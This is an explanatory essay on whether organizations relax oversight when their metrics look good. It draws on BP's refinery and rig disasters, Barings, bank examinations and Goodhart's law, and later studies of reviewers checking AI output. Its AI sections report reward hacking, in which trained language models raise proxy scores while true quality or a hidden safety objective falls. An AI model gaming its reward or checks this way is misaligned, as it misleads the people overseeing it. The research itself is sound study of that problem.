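OpenAI's pauses followed alarming news. The argument about AI also assumes that organizations relax oversight when their numbers are good. Much of the evidence for this comes from inquiries into disasters, and two of the best-documented disasters involved the oil company BP.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. Operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. Liquid poured out of a vent stack and evaporated, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured 180.

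The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that the refinery's recordable injury rate was one-third of the industry average. This rate is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that the rate was their "best ever". Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that their safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

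Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and dropped objects. Engineers call preventing such injuries *personal safety* and preventing leaks, fires and explosions *process safety*. A site's risk of an explosion can therefore rise greatly while its injury rate stays the same.

BP had other figures that were less comforting. After the explosion it set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which the former Secretary of State James Baker chaired. The panel collected these figures for Texas City:

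| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other escapes of material from equipment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

The backlog of inspections was much smaller than the 8,050 of 2000, but escapes had risen by half in two years. BP tracked both figures and included neither in its managers' performance contracts. Managers also had more direct warnings:

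- **March 2004.** A furnace pipe ruptured, and the fire caused $30 million in damage. An inspector had recommended examining the piping in 2003, but nobody had done so.
- **May and September 2004.** Three workers died in two accidents.
- **August 2004.** The process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for over 90 per cent of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year.
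- **January 2005.** Consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".
- **15 March 2005.** The refinery's safety plan warned that it would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

BP's vice president for health and safety in refining later said that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a good number led executives to hold back. But the explanation came after the event, and the executives had other reasons not to intervene. They had asked for a 25 per cent budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager had got less than half of it reversed.

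BP was still checking, though, and its own auditors and consultants found many of the problems. The panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, so the improving rates seem to have weakened BP's response to problems more than its efforts to find them.

Routine work that had ended well was checked less. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half they had left it there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it. If managers had reviewed a few ordinary startups, they would probably have seen the same mistake that led to the explosion.

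The injury rate also affected outside scrutiny. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. After an explosion killed 23 people at a chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer recorded injuries than the rest of manufacturing, and promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account. Yet from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal OSHA did no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at oil refineries, and it had few inspectors trained to do them. Inspectors later found 301 wilful violations at Texas City, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

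### Deepwater Horizon

Before Texas City, three accidents in 2000 at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, had led the company to acknowledge that injury rates can "provide a false sense of security". The same problem came up again in 2010.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died and 17 were injured. According to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, managers were visiting the rig as the danger built up, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

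The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces BP's safety figures for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009. BP reported no deaths, no major incidents and no injuries that kept its own employees off work. It reported no numbers for overdue inspections, assessments of major accident risk, or action on those assessments, although the same set of figures had places for all three. The set had no entry for *well kicks*, in which oil or gas pushes into a well unexpectedly, although several had occurred on Transocean rigs working for BP.

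Transocean required everyone aboard the rig to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. The cards suited hazards that a passer-by could notice, such as missing safety glasses. BP's managers and engineers told investigators that the company's audits, reviews and scorecards also dealt mainly with personal safety. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that Donald Winter, who led the National Academy of Engineering's investigation, said measures such as reducing lost time were important but had little to do with system safety.

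The investigators' findings support the claim that a company can work hard at one kind of safety and take its success as evidence about another. Seven years without a lost-time injury may have reassured people, but the findings don't show that anyone checked the Macondo well less carefully because of it. Transocean had a relevant warning in December 2009, when oil and gas flowed up a well onto one of its rigs in the North Sea and the crew narrowly escaped disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that investigators thought the lessons from that incident could have helped at Macondo.

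### Barings

The injury rates in both of BP's disasters may have been accurate. At Barings, a London merchant bank, the good figures were false. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, was supposed to be making small, nearly riskless profits from differences between the prices of the same contracts in Singapore and Osaka. He was really betting on Japanese share prices and hiding his losses in an account numbered 88888. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision (1995), in its *Report of the Board of Banking Supervision Inquiry into the Circumstances of the Collapse of Barings*, set the profits he reported against the actual results:

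| Period | Reported (£ million) | Actual (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | +1.2 | −2 |
| 1993 | +8.8 | −21 |
| 1994 | +28.5 | −185 |
| January and February 1995 | +18.6 | −619 |

The total loss of £827 million was more than the bank could bear, and it collapsed in February 1995.

Barings' reported profits should have prompted questions because they were so large. Other traders could see the same prices in Singapore and Osaka, and competition normally keeps profits from trading on the differences small. But in September 1993, the bank's chairman, Peter Baring, told a Bank of England official that it was "not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business".

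Barings sent internal auditors to Singapore in the summer of 1994. They warned that Leeson was in charge of both trading and the *back office*, the staff who record and settle trades, and recommended separating the two. He was still running both when the bank collapsed. As at Texas City, managers who believed the business was doing well had not fixed a known weakness.

### The cases nobody investigates

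Inquiries start after disasters, so these cases have the same weakness as the evidence for practical drift. If most chemical plants have good injury records, most plants that explode will have them too, even if the records did not contribute to the explosions.

No one opens an inquiry when executives leave a refinery alone because its figures are good and nothing goes wrong. The Baker panel partly avoided this problem by visiting all five of BP's American refineries, including the four that had not just had a disaster like the explosion at Texas City. It found that people tolerated serious departures from safe practice at every one. BP had used injury rates to judge process safety across its refineries, and the panel thought the practice was common in the industry. Reliance on injury rates therefore can't by itself explain why the explosion happened at Texas City. Texas City did have far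 more escapes of material than the others, with 607 in 2004. Toledo had the next most, 99 in 2005, though it is a much smaller refinery.

Failures of oversight can also go unnoticed when they don't lead to visible losses. If Japanese share prices had risen in early 1995, Leeson might have recovered some of his losses, and his false profits might still have been counted as a success.

### Investors in good times

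In *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, the financial economists Paul Povel, Rajdeep Singh and Andrew Winton (2007) modelled when investors will pay to find out the truth about firms that can falsify their reports.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an investor gains 10 by funding a sound firm, loses 50 by funding an unsound one, and can pay 4 to check any firm's accounts. A quarter of unsound firms fake good accounts.

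- In a slump, 40 of 100 firms are unsound, so 10 of the 70 good reports are fake. Checking a good report saves the investor 7.1 on average, so it is worth the cost.
- In a boom, 12 of 100 firms are unsound, so 3 of the 91 good reports are fake. Checking a good report saves only 1.6, so the investor accepts it.

Unsound firms can work this out too. In the boom, seven of the 12 could fake their accounts before it became worthwhile for investors to check good reports. Fraud can therefore rise because investors are behaving sensibly. If times are extremely good, investors will fund even firms with weak accounts, so firms have less reason to fake them. When the boom ends, investors start checking again and discover the frauds.

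Tracy Yue Wang, Winton and Xiaoyun Yu (2010) tested this in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* on roughly 3,300 American companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. They identified fraud from later enforcement cases and shareholder lawsuits. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about a company's industry, but less likely when they were extremely optimistic, as the model predicts. Changes in investors' monitoring explained part of this pattern, as did executives' short-term pay.

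The sample includes companies never accused of fraud, which is an advantage over the disaster inquiries. But Wang and colleagues could observe only frauds that somebody caught, and shareholders are more likely to sue after a boom collapses. They used a statistical method meant to separate committing fraud from being caught, and their results depend partly on how well it does so. The evidence also concerns optimism about a whole industry, which is slightly different from one firm's run of good results.

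### Successful firms after conditions change

In *The Paradox of Success* (2000), Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith followed American airlines and trucking companies over ten years that included deregulation, when the government removed many of its controls on prices and routes. Companies that had done better before deregulation tended to keep their old strategies afterwards, and performance declined at those that persisted more.

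A laboratory experiment in the same paper is closer to a test of scrutiny than the paper's evidence on strategy change. Participants ran a simulated business through a drastic change in conditions. Those who had been more successful were more satisfied and more confident that their strategy was right, and they sought less information from critics. So success can make people less willing to hear that something is wrong, at least in a simulation, where participants have no careers or budgets at stake.

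In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found that pharmaceutical companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error. That attention faded as the companies turned to other goals, such as developing new drugs, which made further errors more likely until another one brought attention back to safety.

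This is some of the best evidence that oversight relaxes when nothing goes wrong. But it doesn't show whether managers took the absence of errors as proof that their drugs were safe or became busy with something else. In the first case they need better evidence about safety, while in the second they may need a fixed schedule of checks.

### Fewer inspections for a good record

US law requires supervisors to examine most banks on site at least once every 12 months, but smaller banks with good records can go 18 months between examinations. A bank qualifies if it has plenty of capital, if its latest examination put it and its management in the top two of five grades, and if it meets some other conditions. Congress has repeatedly raised the size limit, from $100 million in assets in the early 1990s to $3 billion in 2018.

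As in Harrington's model of pollution inspections, the good record comes from inspectors' findings, but these go out of date. In *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model based on banks' regular financial reports. The model usually predicted failure better once a rating was more than about six months old. With an 18-month cycle, supervisors rely on old ratings much of the time unless they also watch the reports banks send in between.

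*The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu (2014), tests whether less frequent examinations hurt banks' performance. It compares banks just above and just below the size limits in the examination rule. These banks closely resemble each other, but those above a limit need more frequent examinations. More frequent examinations reduced loan losses and late repayments, and raised profits. This is stronger evidence than a disaster inquiry can provide, because it compares similar banks whether or not anything went wrong.

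The longer cycle therefore seems to have a downside, even when a bank has earned it from an independent examiner. The rule may still be a good one, because examiners can use the time they save to visit weaker banks, where they are more likely to find trouble. A comparison of banks on either side of a size limit leaves out whatever they find there.

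## Are metrics most misleading where they look best?

Examining well-rated banks less often would do little harm if good ratings were as reliable as bad ones. The argument about AI assumes that good results are less reliable. Its third premise is that the proxy gap widens as an organization works harder to improve its numbers. Part of this worry follows from arithmetic, even if everyone is honest.

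### Luck among the top scorers

Suppose a health service gives each of its hospitals a quality score, M, which is the hospital's true quality, V, plus an error, E. The error comes from chance, such as a mild winter or a run of easy patients, and is unrelated to the hospital's true quality. Both V and E follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. True quality averages 100 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8, and the error averages zero with a standard deviation of 6.

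For normal quantities, the average error among hospitals with a given score rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of the line is the covariance of E and M, which measures how far they move together, divided by the variance of M. Because E is independent of V, that covariance is just the variance of E. So the average error among hospitals scoring m is

var(E) / (var(V) + var(E)) × (m − 100)

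The variances are the squares of the standard deviations, 64 and 36, so the slope is 36/100, or 0.36. Hospitals that score 120 have an average error of 7.2 and an average true quality of 112.8. A score of 120 can come from high quality or good luck, and usually comes from some of both. Hospitals that score 80 have an average error of −7.2 and an average true quality of 87.2.

Now suppose the health service inspects only hospitals that score below 90, about 16 per cent of all hospitals. Inspectors will find that these hospitals are on average 5.5 points better than their scores, and may conclude that the score understates quality. The 16 per cent that score above 110 are on average 5.5 points worse than their scores, but inspectors don't visit them.

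The rule is still sensible. The errors are as large at the bottom as at the top, and the low scorers really are the worst hospitals, so the inspectors are going where patients most need help. The best scores include the largest exaggerations, but false passes are most common just above the pass mark, so an inspector looking for them should start there. If the requirement is a true quality of 100, a hospital scoring 101 has a 45 per cent chance of falling short, one scoring 105 a 25 per cent chance, and one scoring 120 a 0.4 per cent chance.

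### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best-looking option has the same effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are equally good and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options it is about 2 too high, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation.

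The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and at 0.07 when they are three apart. These figures replace the 0.22 and 0.00 they first published, which came from a mistake in their simulation.

Their remedy, "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about the options. In the hospital example, this means moving each score 36 per cent of the way back to 100. The correction can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. A hospital that scores 120 with the usual error has an expected quality of 112.8. One that scores 118 with an error of 2 has an expected quality of 116.9, so it is probably better.

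Companies that launch the product changes with the best test results tend to overestimate how much those changes help. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd and five co-authors (2026), presents a correction that reduced this bias more than existing methods did in simulations and evaluations at Meta.

These corrections require a good idea of how large the errors are. An organization that never checks its high scorers must assume that their errors resemble everyone else's. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* proposes scrutinizing the best-looking options most, the opposite of result-triggered oversight. That makes sense if the health service wants to copy its best hospital's methods, because it will act on the top score. If it wants to fix its worst hospital, it should scrutinize the lowest scores.

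### Why the gap might grow

Selection can explain a gap between scores and quality at one moment, but not why it would grow. If the error is luck that varies independently from quarter to quarter, hospitals that score 120 now will average 112.8 next quarter, and the exaggeration will disappear. If the error comes from something lasting, such as a healthy local population, the gap will stay at 7.2. It will grow only if something keeps raising scores more than quality.

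Incentives can make metrics most misleading where they look best. Suppose a hospital gains 2 by exaggerating its score and loses 20 if an inspector catches it, and the health service inspects 40 per cent of low scorers each quarter but only 5 per cent of high scorers. The expected penalty for exaggerating is 8 for a low scorer, which is more than the gain, and 1 for a high scorer, which is less. The break-even inspection rate is 10 per cent.

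Some low scorers can also escape the higher rate. If the line is at 90, a hospital with a true score of 88 can report 92 and face only a 5 per cent chance of inspection. The 40 per cent rate still deters only hospitals too far below the line to reach it.

Good scores keep inspectors away. With a 5 per cent chance of inspection each quarter, a hospital has a 54 per cent chance of going three years without a visit. If each new exaggeration carries the same gain and penalty, high scorers therefore have a reason to exaggerate a little more every quarter.

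With 16 per cent of hospitals below the line, the health service is inspecting about 10.5 per cent of all hospitals each quarter. If it chose the same number at random, every hospital's chance of inspection would be just above the break-even rate, and hospitals would no longer gain by exaggerating. But inspectors would visit the weakest hospitals only about a quarter as often as they do now.

The example assumes that managers weigh the odds and have no scruples. Many managers don't behave like this, and Audit Scotland found only a few misused waiting-list codes outside NHS Lothian. The example also assumes that hospitals, unlike Townsend's borrower, gain from high scores, as the mine manager did from high valuations.

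### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways this can happen, which the hospital's clinics can illustrate:

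| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top clinic had an unusually easy quarter |
| Extremal | The metric reaches values at which it no longer tracks the goal | Shorter appointments cut waits until doctors start missing diagnoses |
| Causal | Managers act on something that accompanies the goal without causing it | Well-run clinics have tidy records and short waits, so the board orders every clinic to tidy its records |
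| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the metric | Booking staff stop the clock to meet a target |

Manheim and Garrabrant include the *cobra effect* in the adversarial variant. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

They write that the regressional variant "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest to beat. Both can be right, because an organization can't stop luck from inflating its top scores, but it can adjust those scores downward, as Smith and Winkler recommend. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate, since the change comes suddenly and outside the range anyone has observed.

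Luck alone also widens the gap when an organization chooses from more options. In the hospital example, the best of three hospitals scores about 8.5 points above average, of which 5.4 are real and 3.0 are luck. The best of 30 scores 20.4 points above average, of which 13.1 are real and 7.4 are luck. The gap more than doubles, but so does the real gain.

What happens at the extremes depends on the kind of error. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) showed that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more, selecting ever higher scores keeps improving the goal. They call this case *benign*. But the correlation between score and goal weakens among the top scorers. In the hospital example, it is 0.8 across all hospitals and about 0.5 among those scoring above 110.

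Errors that are occasionally enormous are more dangerous. Suppose a recording fault adds 50 points to the score of one hospital in every 1,000. A hospital that scores 120 is still probably very good. Hospitals that score 150 almost certainly have the fault, and their true quality averages about 100. Similarly, Nick Leeson's reported profits at Barings were far too high for the business he was supposed to be in.

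*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers metrics whose errors take extreme values more often, in a precise mathematical sense, than the goal does. In that case, among the top scores, higher scores go with worse results. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which selecting ever higher scores drives the goal to its minimum, partly because the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

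### Training AI on a flawed score

AI developers run into Goodhart's law when they train chatbots. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers. They use these to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would prefer. Then they train the chatbot to score well with the reward model, or have it write several answers and keep the one that scores highest, a method called *best-of-n*.

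*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of what can go wrong. A chatbot responds to a question with one of three answers:

| Answer | How often | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Developers who checked a few ordinary answers would be satisfied, because A is better than B and scores higher. They would seldom see C. But best-of-n finds C more and more often as n grows:

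| Answers written | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing from four answers helps, but choosing from 20 leaves the chatbot slightly worse than not choosing at all. The score rises throughout.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern at OpenAI. Getting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimized harder against a small model, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it fitted the formula

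R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. True quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it with up to 60,000.

They reasoned that ordinary noise could not explain the fall, because with noise alone the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. They attributed most of the fall to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers are usually better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the chatbot will then write answers longer than anyone wants.

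Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A chatbot with five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) started out better and gained less from the training, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as the smaller chatbot's. This counts slightly against the idea that more capable AI systems exploit their measures more. But Gao and colleagues tested only two chatbot sizes, and warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately.

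### What later experiments found

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses once. It can improve throughout, worsen throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, although their theorem also allows steady improvement. They also devised a procedure for stopping at the peak, but it needs true scores as well as proxy scores, so somebody still has to judge the answers directly.

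More data helps, but only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. They conclude that developers should let a chatbot move further from its original answers no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data grows, because moving faster risks over-optimization. They have not yet tested this with human judges or with full training of a chatbot.

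Other recent experiments did train models, and in some of them the true score fell sharply. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised the proxy score to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The true score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the training data, and was zero after the second. Restricting the directions in which training could change the model kept the true score higher.

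The legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) is the closest case to the worry that good appearances mislead. After training, its answers to 141 of 320 test questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers also became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. Someone who judged the model by how its answers read would have thought it had improved.

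In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models played simple grid games that had a visible score and a hidden safety objective. Training on the visible score reliably raised it, but safety did not improve and sometimes got worse.

These experiments show that optimization can widen the gap and make results on the real goal worse, but not how often this happens when companies train their products. Researchers who study the problem tend to choose settings where they expect to find it. They also need a true score to compare with the proxy, and a company may not have one. Other researchers have measured false passes in AI benchmarks directly, but a single measurement doesn't show whether optimization is increasing the rate.

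*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. It argues that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces good results. Most known examples of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign, the paper notes, and developers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

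### When good scores can be trusted

The effect of optimizing a flawed score depends on whether its errors favour the options that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is always wrong by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly. If every hospital's score were 10 points too high, the highest scorer would still be the best hospital. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in claiming that too much training on a flawed score will eventually make quality drop.

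The gap between a metric and its goal can also grow when the work itself gets no worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an altered prompt that raised a score for the quality of a system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying expected wording. The system became no more precise at finding defects, so the higher score was misleading.

The overstatement is also small when the errors are small compared with the real differences. If the standard deviation of the error in the hospital scores were 1 instead of 6, a score of 120 would be too high by only 0.3 on average. Launch records also have relatively small errors. Even an accurate metric must still track the goal closely, which BP's injury rates did not.

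Finally, some errors pull good scores down. If the best surgeons take the sickest patients, their raw survival rates understate their skill. In the hospital example, a correlation of −0.75 between quality and error would make the top scores accurate on average, and a stronger negative correlation would make them too low. In that last case, inspectors looking for exaggeration among the top hospitals would find that those hospitals were better than their scores suggested.

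## Do people check AI less as it gets better?

A misleading score does less harm if somebody examines the work behind it. When AI does the work, the examiner is usually a person who reads its output and can overrule it. If people read less carefully as AI improves, they will miss more of its remaining errors, as the argument about AI and scrutiny predicts. But reading less may be a good use of time when there are fewer errors to find, so a fall in checking does not in itself show that anyone is making a mistake.

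### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

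He randomly gave each recruiter an algorithm that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was almost always right, or none. He also told them how accurate their algorithm was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications. These are the estimates for the other 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| Algorithm's accuracy | Recruiters followed its advice | Seconds per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
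|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 20 | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters whose algorithm was 85 per cent accurate followed it more often than those whose algorithm was 75 per cent accurate, and spent about a third less time on each application. Dell'Acqua concluded that they also judged less accurately. They scored lower on a ten-point scale that accounts for how confident they were, but the difference was only just statistically significant at the usual level. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap in correct decisions. The safer conclusion is that the more accurate algorithm did not lead to better decisions.

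It is less clear that the better algorithm made anyone careless. Recruiters who had it spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no algorithm, so the difference in time came from the worse algorithm slowing people down. The number of sections they opened in each application did not clearly differ either. Recruiters with the better algorithm were right 74 per cent of the time, but would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had simply copied it. They lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice.

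Dell'Acqua explained the recruiters' effort with a simple model. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and reading an application closely takes effort she values at 0.1 and always reveals the right answer. If the algorithm is 80 per cent sure about a candidate, relying on it is worth 0.8 and reading is worth 0.9, so she reads and is always right. If a better algorithm is 95 per cent sure, relying on it is worth 0.95, so she stops reading and is wrong one time in 20. In general, she reads only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C, where C is the value she puts on that effort. As the algorithm improves, her accuracy therefore falls when she stops reading and then rises.

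The recruiter in this example gains from the better algorithm, getting 0.95 instead of 0.9. Her employer loses only if a wrong decision harms the employer more than it harms her. Dell'Acqua's model also assumes, for simplicity, that close reading always reveals the truth, but recruiters without an algorithm were right only 72 per cent of the time. Reading less can therefore improve decisions when the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiter.

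The experiment compared people using different algorithms for about an hour. The differences in accuracy between the groups were about the same in the first and second halves of the 32 applications, so the experiment provides no evidence that people grow complacent as successes accumulate.

### How much checking AI deserves

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, worked out how long a person should spend checking an AI's drafts. Write q for the share of drafts that contain an error, κ for the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R for the time it takes to fix one, and c for the time it costs later if the error escapes. If the checker might find the error at any moment with equal chance, the best checking time is

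V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time at all. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten, and an escaped error costs ten hours. The threshold q† is then 0.85 per cent, and the formula gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts whose error escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
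| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A person who follows this rule checks less as the AI improves, and she is right to. A rise in the share of drafts with an error she missed would be the sign that she was checking too little.

Suppose a reviewer believes that 1 per cent of the AI's drafts contain an error when 10 per cent do. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and misses errors in 8.5 per cent of them. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but once the missed errors are counted, she loses 33.5 minutes. If she had thought the AI ten times worse than it was, she would have lost only seven minutes, so trusting the AI too little wastes less time than trusting it too much.

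Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs with nine figures each. A smaller model wrote the briefs, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup of a figure as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs contained an error.

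When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up either none or all of the nine figures in 96 per cent of reviews. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it looked up none in three reviews out of four. At 5 per cent, it looked up all nine in 54 per cent of reviews, and from 10 per cent upwards it always did.

Lijo then told the reviewer, an AI model, that 3 per cent of briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30 per cent. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3 per cent figure unverified and still looked up nothing.

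One AI model following prices in its instructions is not direct evidence about people. But this reviewer missed errors because it misjudged how common they were, even though it had seen no run of good drafts to make it complacent. People could make the same mistake without being complacent, for instance by believing an AI company's advertising.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Programmers who work together usually submit each change to their code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the project. AI coding agents now submit them too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These people made 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with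 the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict. Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less approving.

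To check whether reviewers had become more lenient about all code, Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. Reviewers approved 38 per cent of these in January and 29 per cent in June. They approved 31 per cent of the agents' requests in January, but by June that rate was about ten points higher than the rate for people's. The agents' requests did not get shorter over the period, so reviewers were not approving more because they had less to read.

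Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, which is the study's main gap. All four main agents received updates during 2025, so reviewers who approved more of their code may have been right to. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against the idea that the agents' code was simply improving for everyone. But experience can also lead to better code, if people learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them.

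Yu and colleagues thought the fall in comments was a sign of habit. They argued that reviewers with good reasons for their trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But Lijo's model implies that a sensible reviewer also inspects less when errors become rarer. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

Some of the fall in comments may just reflect the rise in approvals. Suppose reviewers always leave an average of 0.3 comments on a request they approve and 1.28 on any other. When approvals rise from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, the overall average falls from 1.01 to 0.86, about two-thirds of the fall that Yu and colleagues found. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut their comments most, but this would happen even if they commented as much as before on each kind of request.

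The median delay between a request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 in the second. Yu and colleagues suggested that reviewers had a growing backlog. The delay includes all the time before anyone opens the request, so it doesn't measure how long people spent reading.

### Users who approve more and interrupt more

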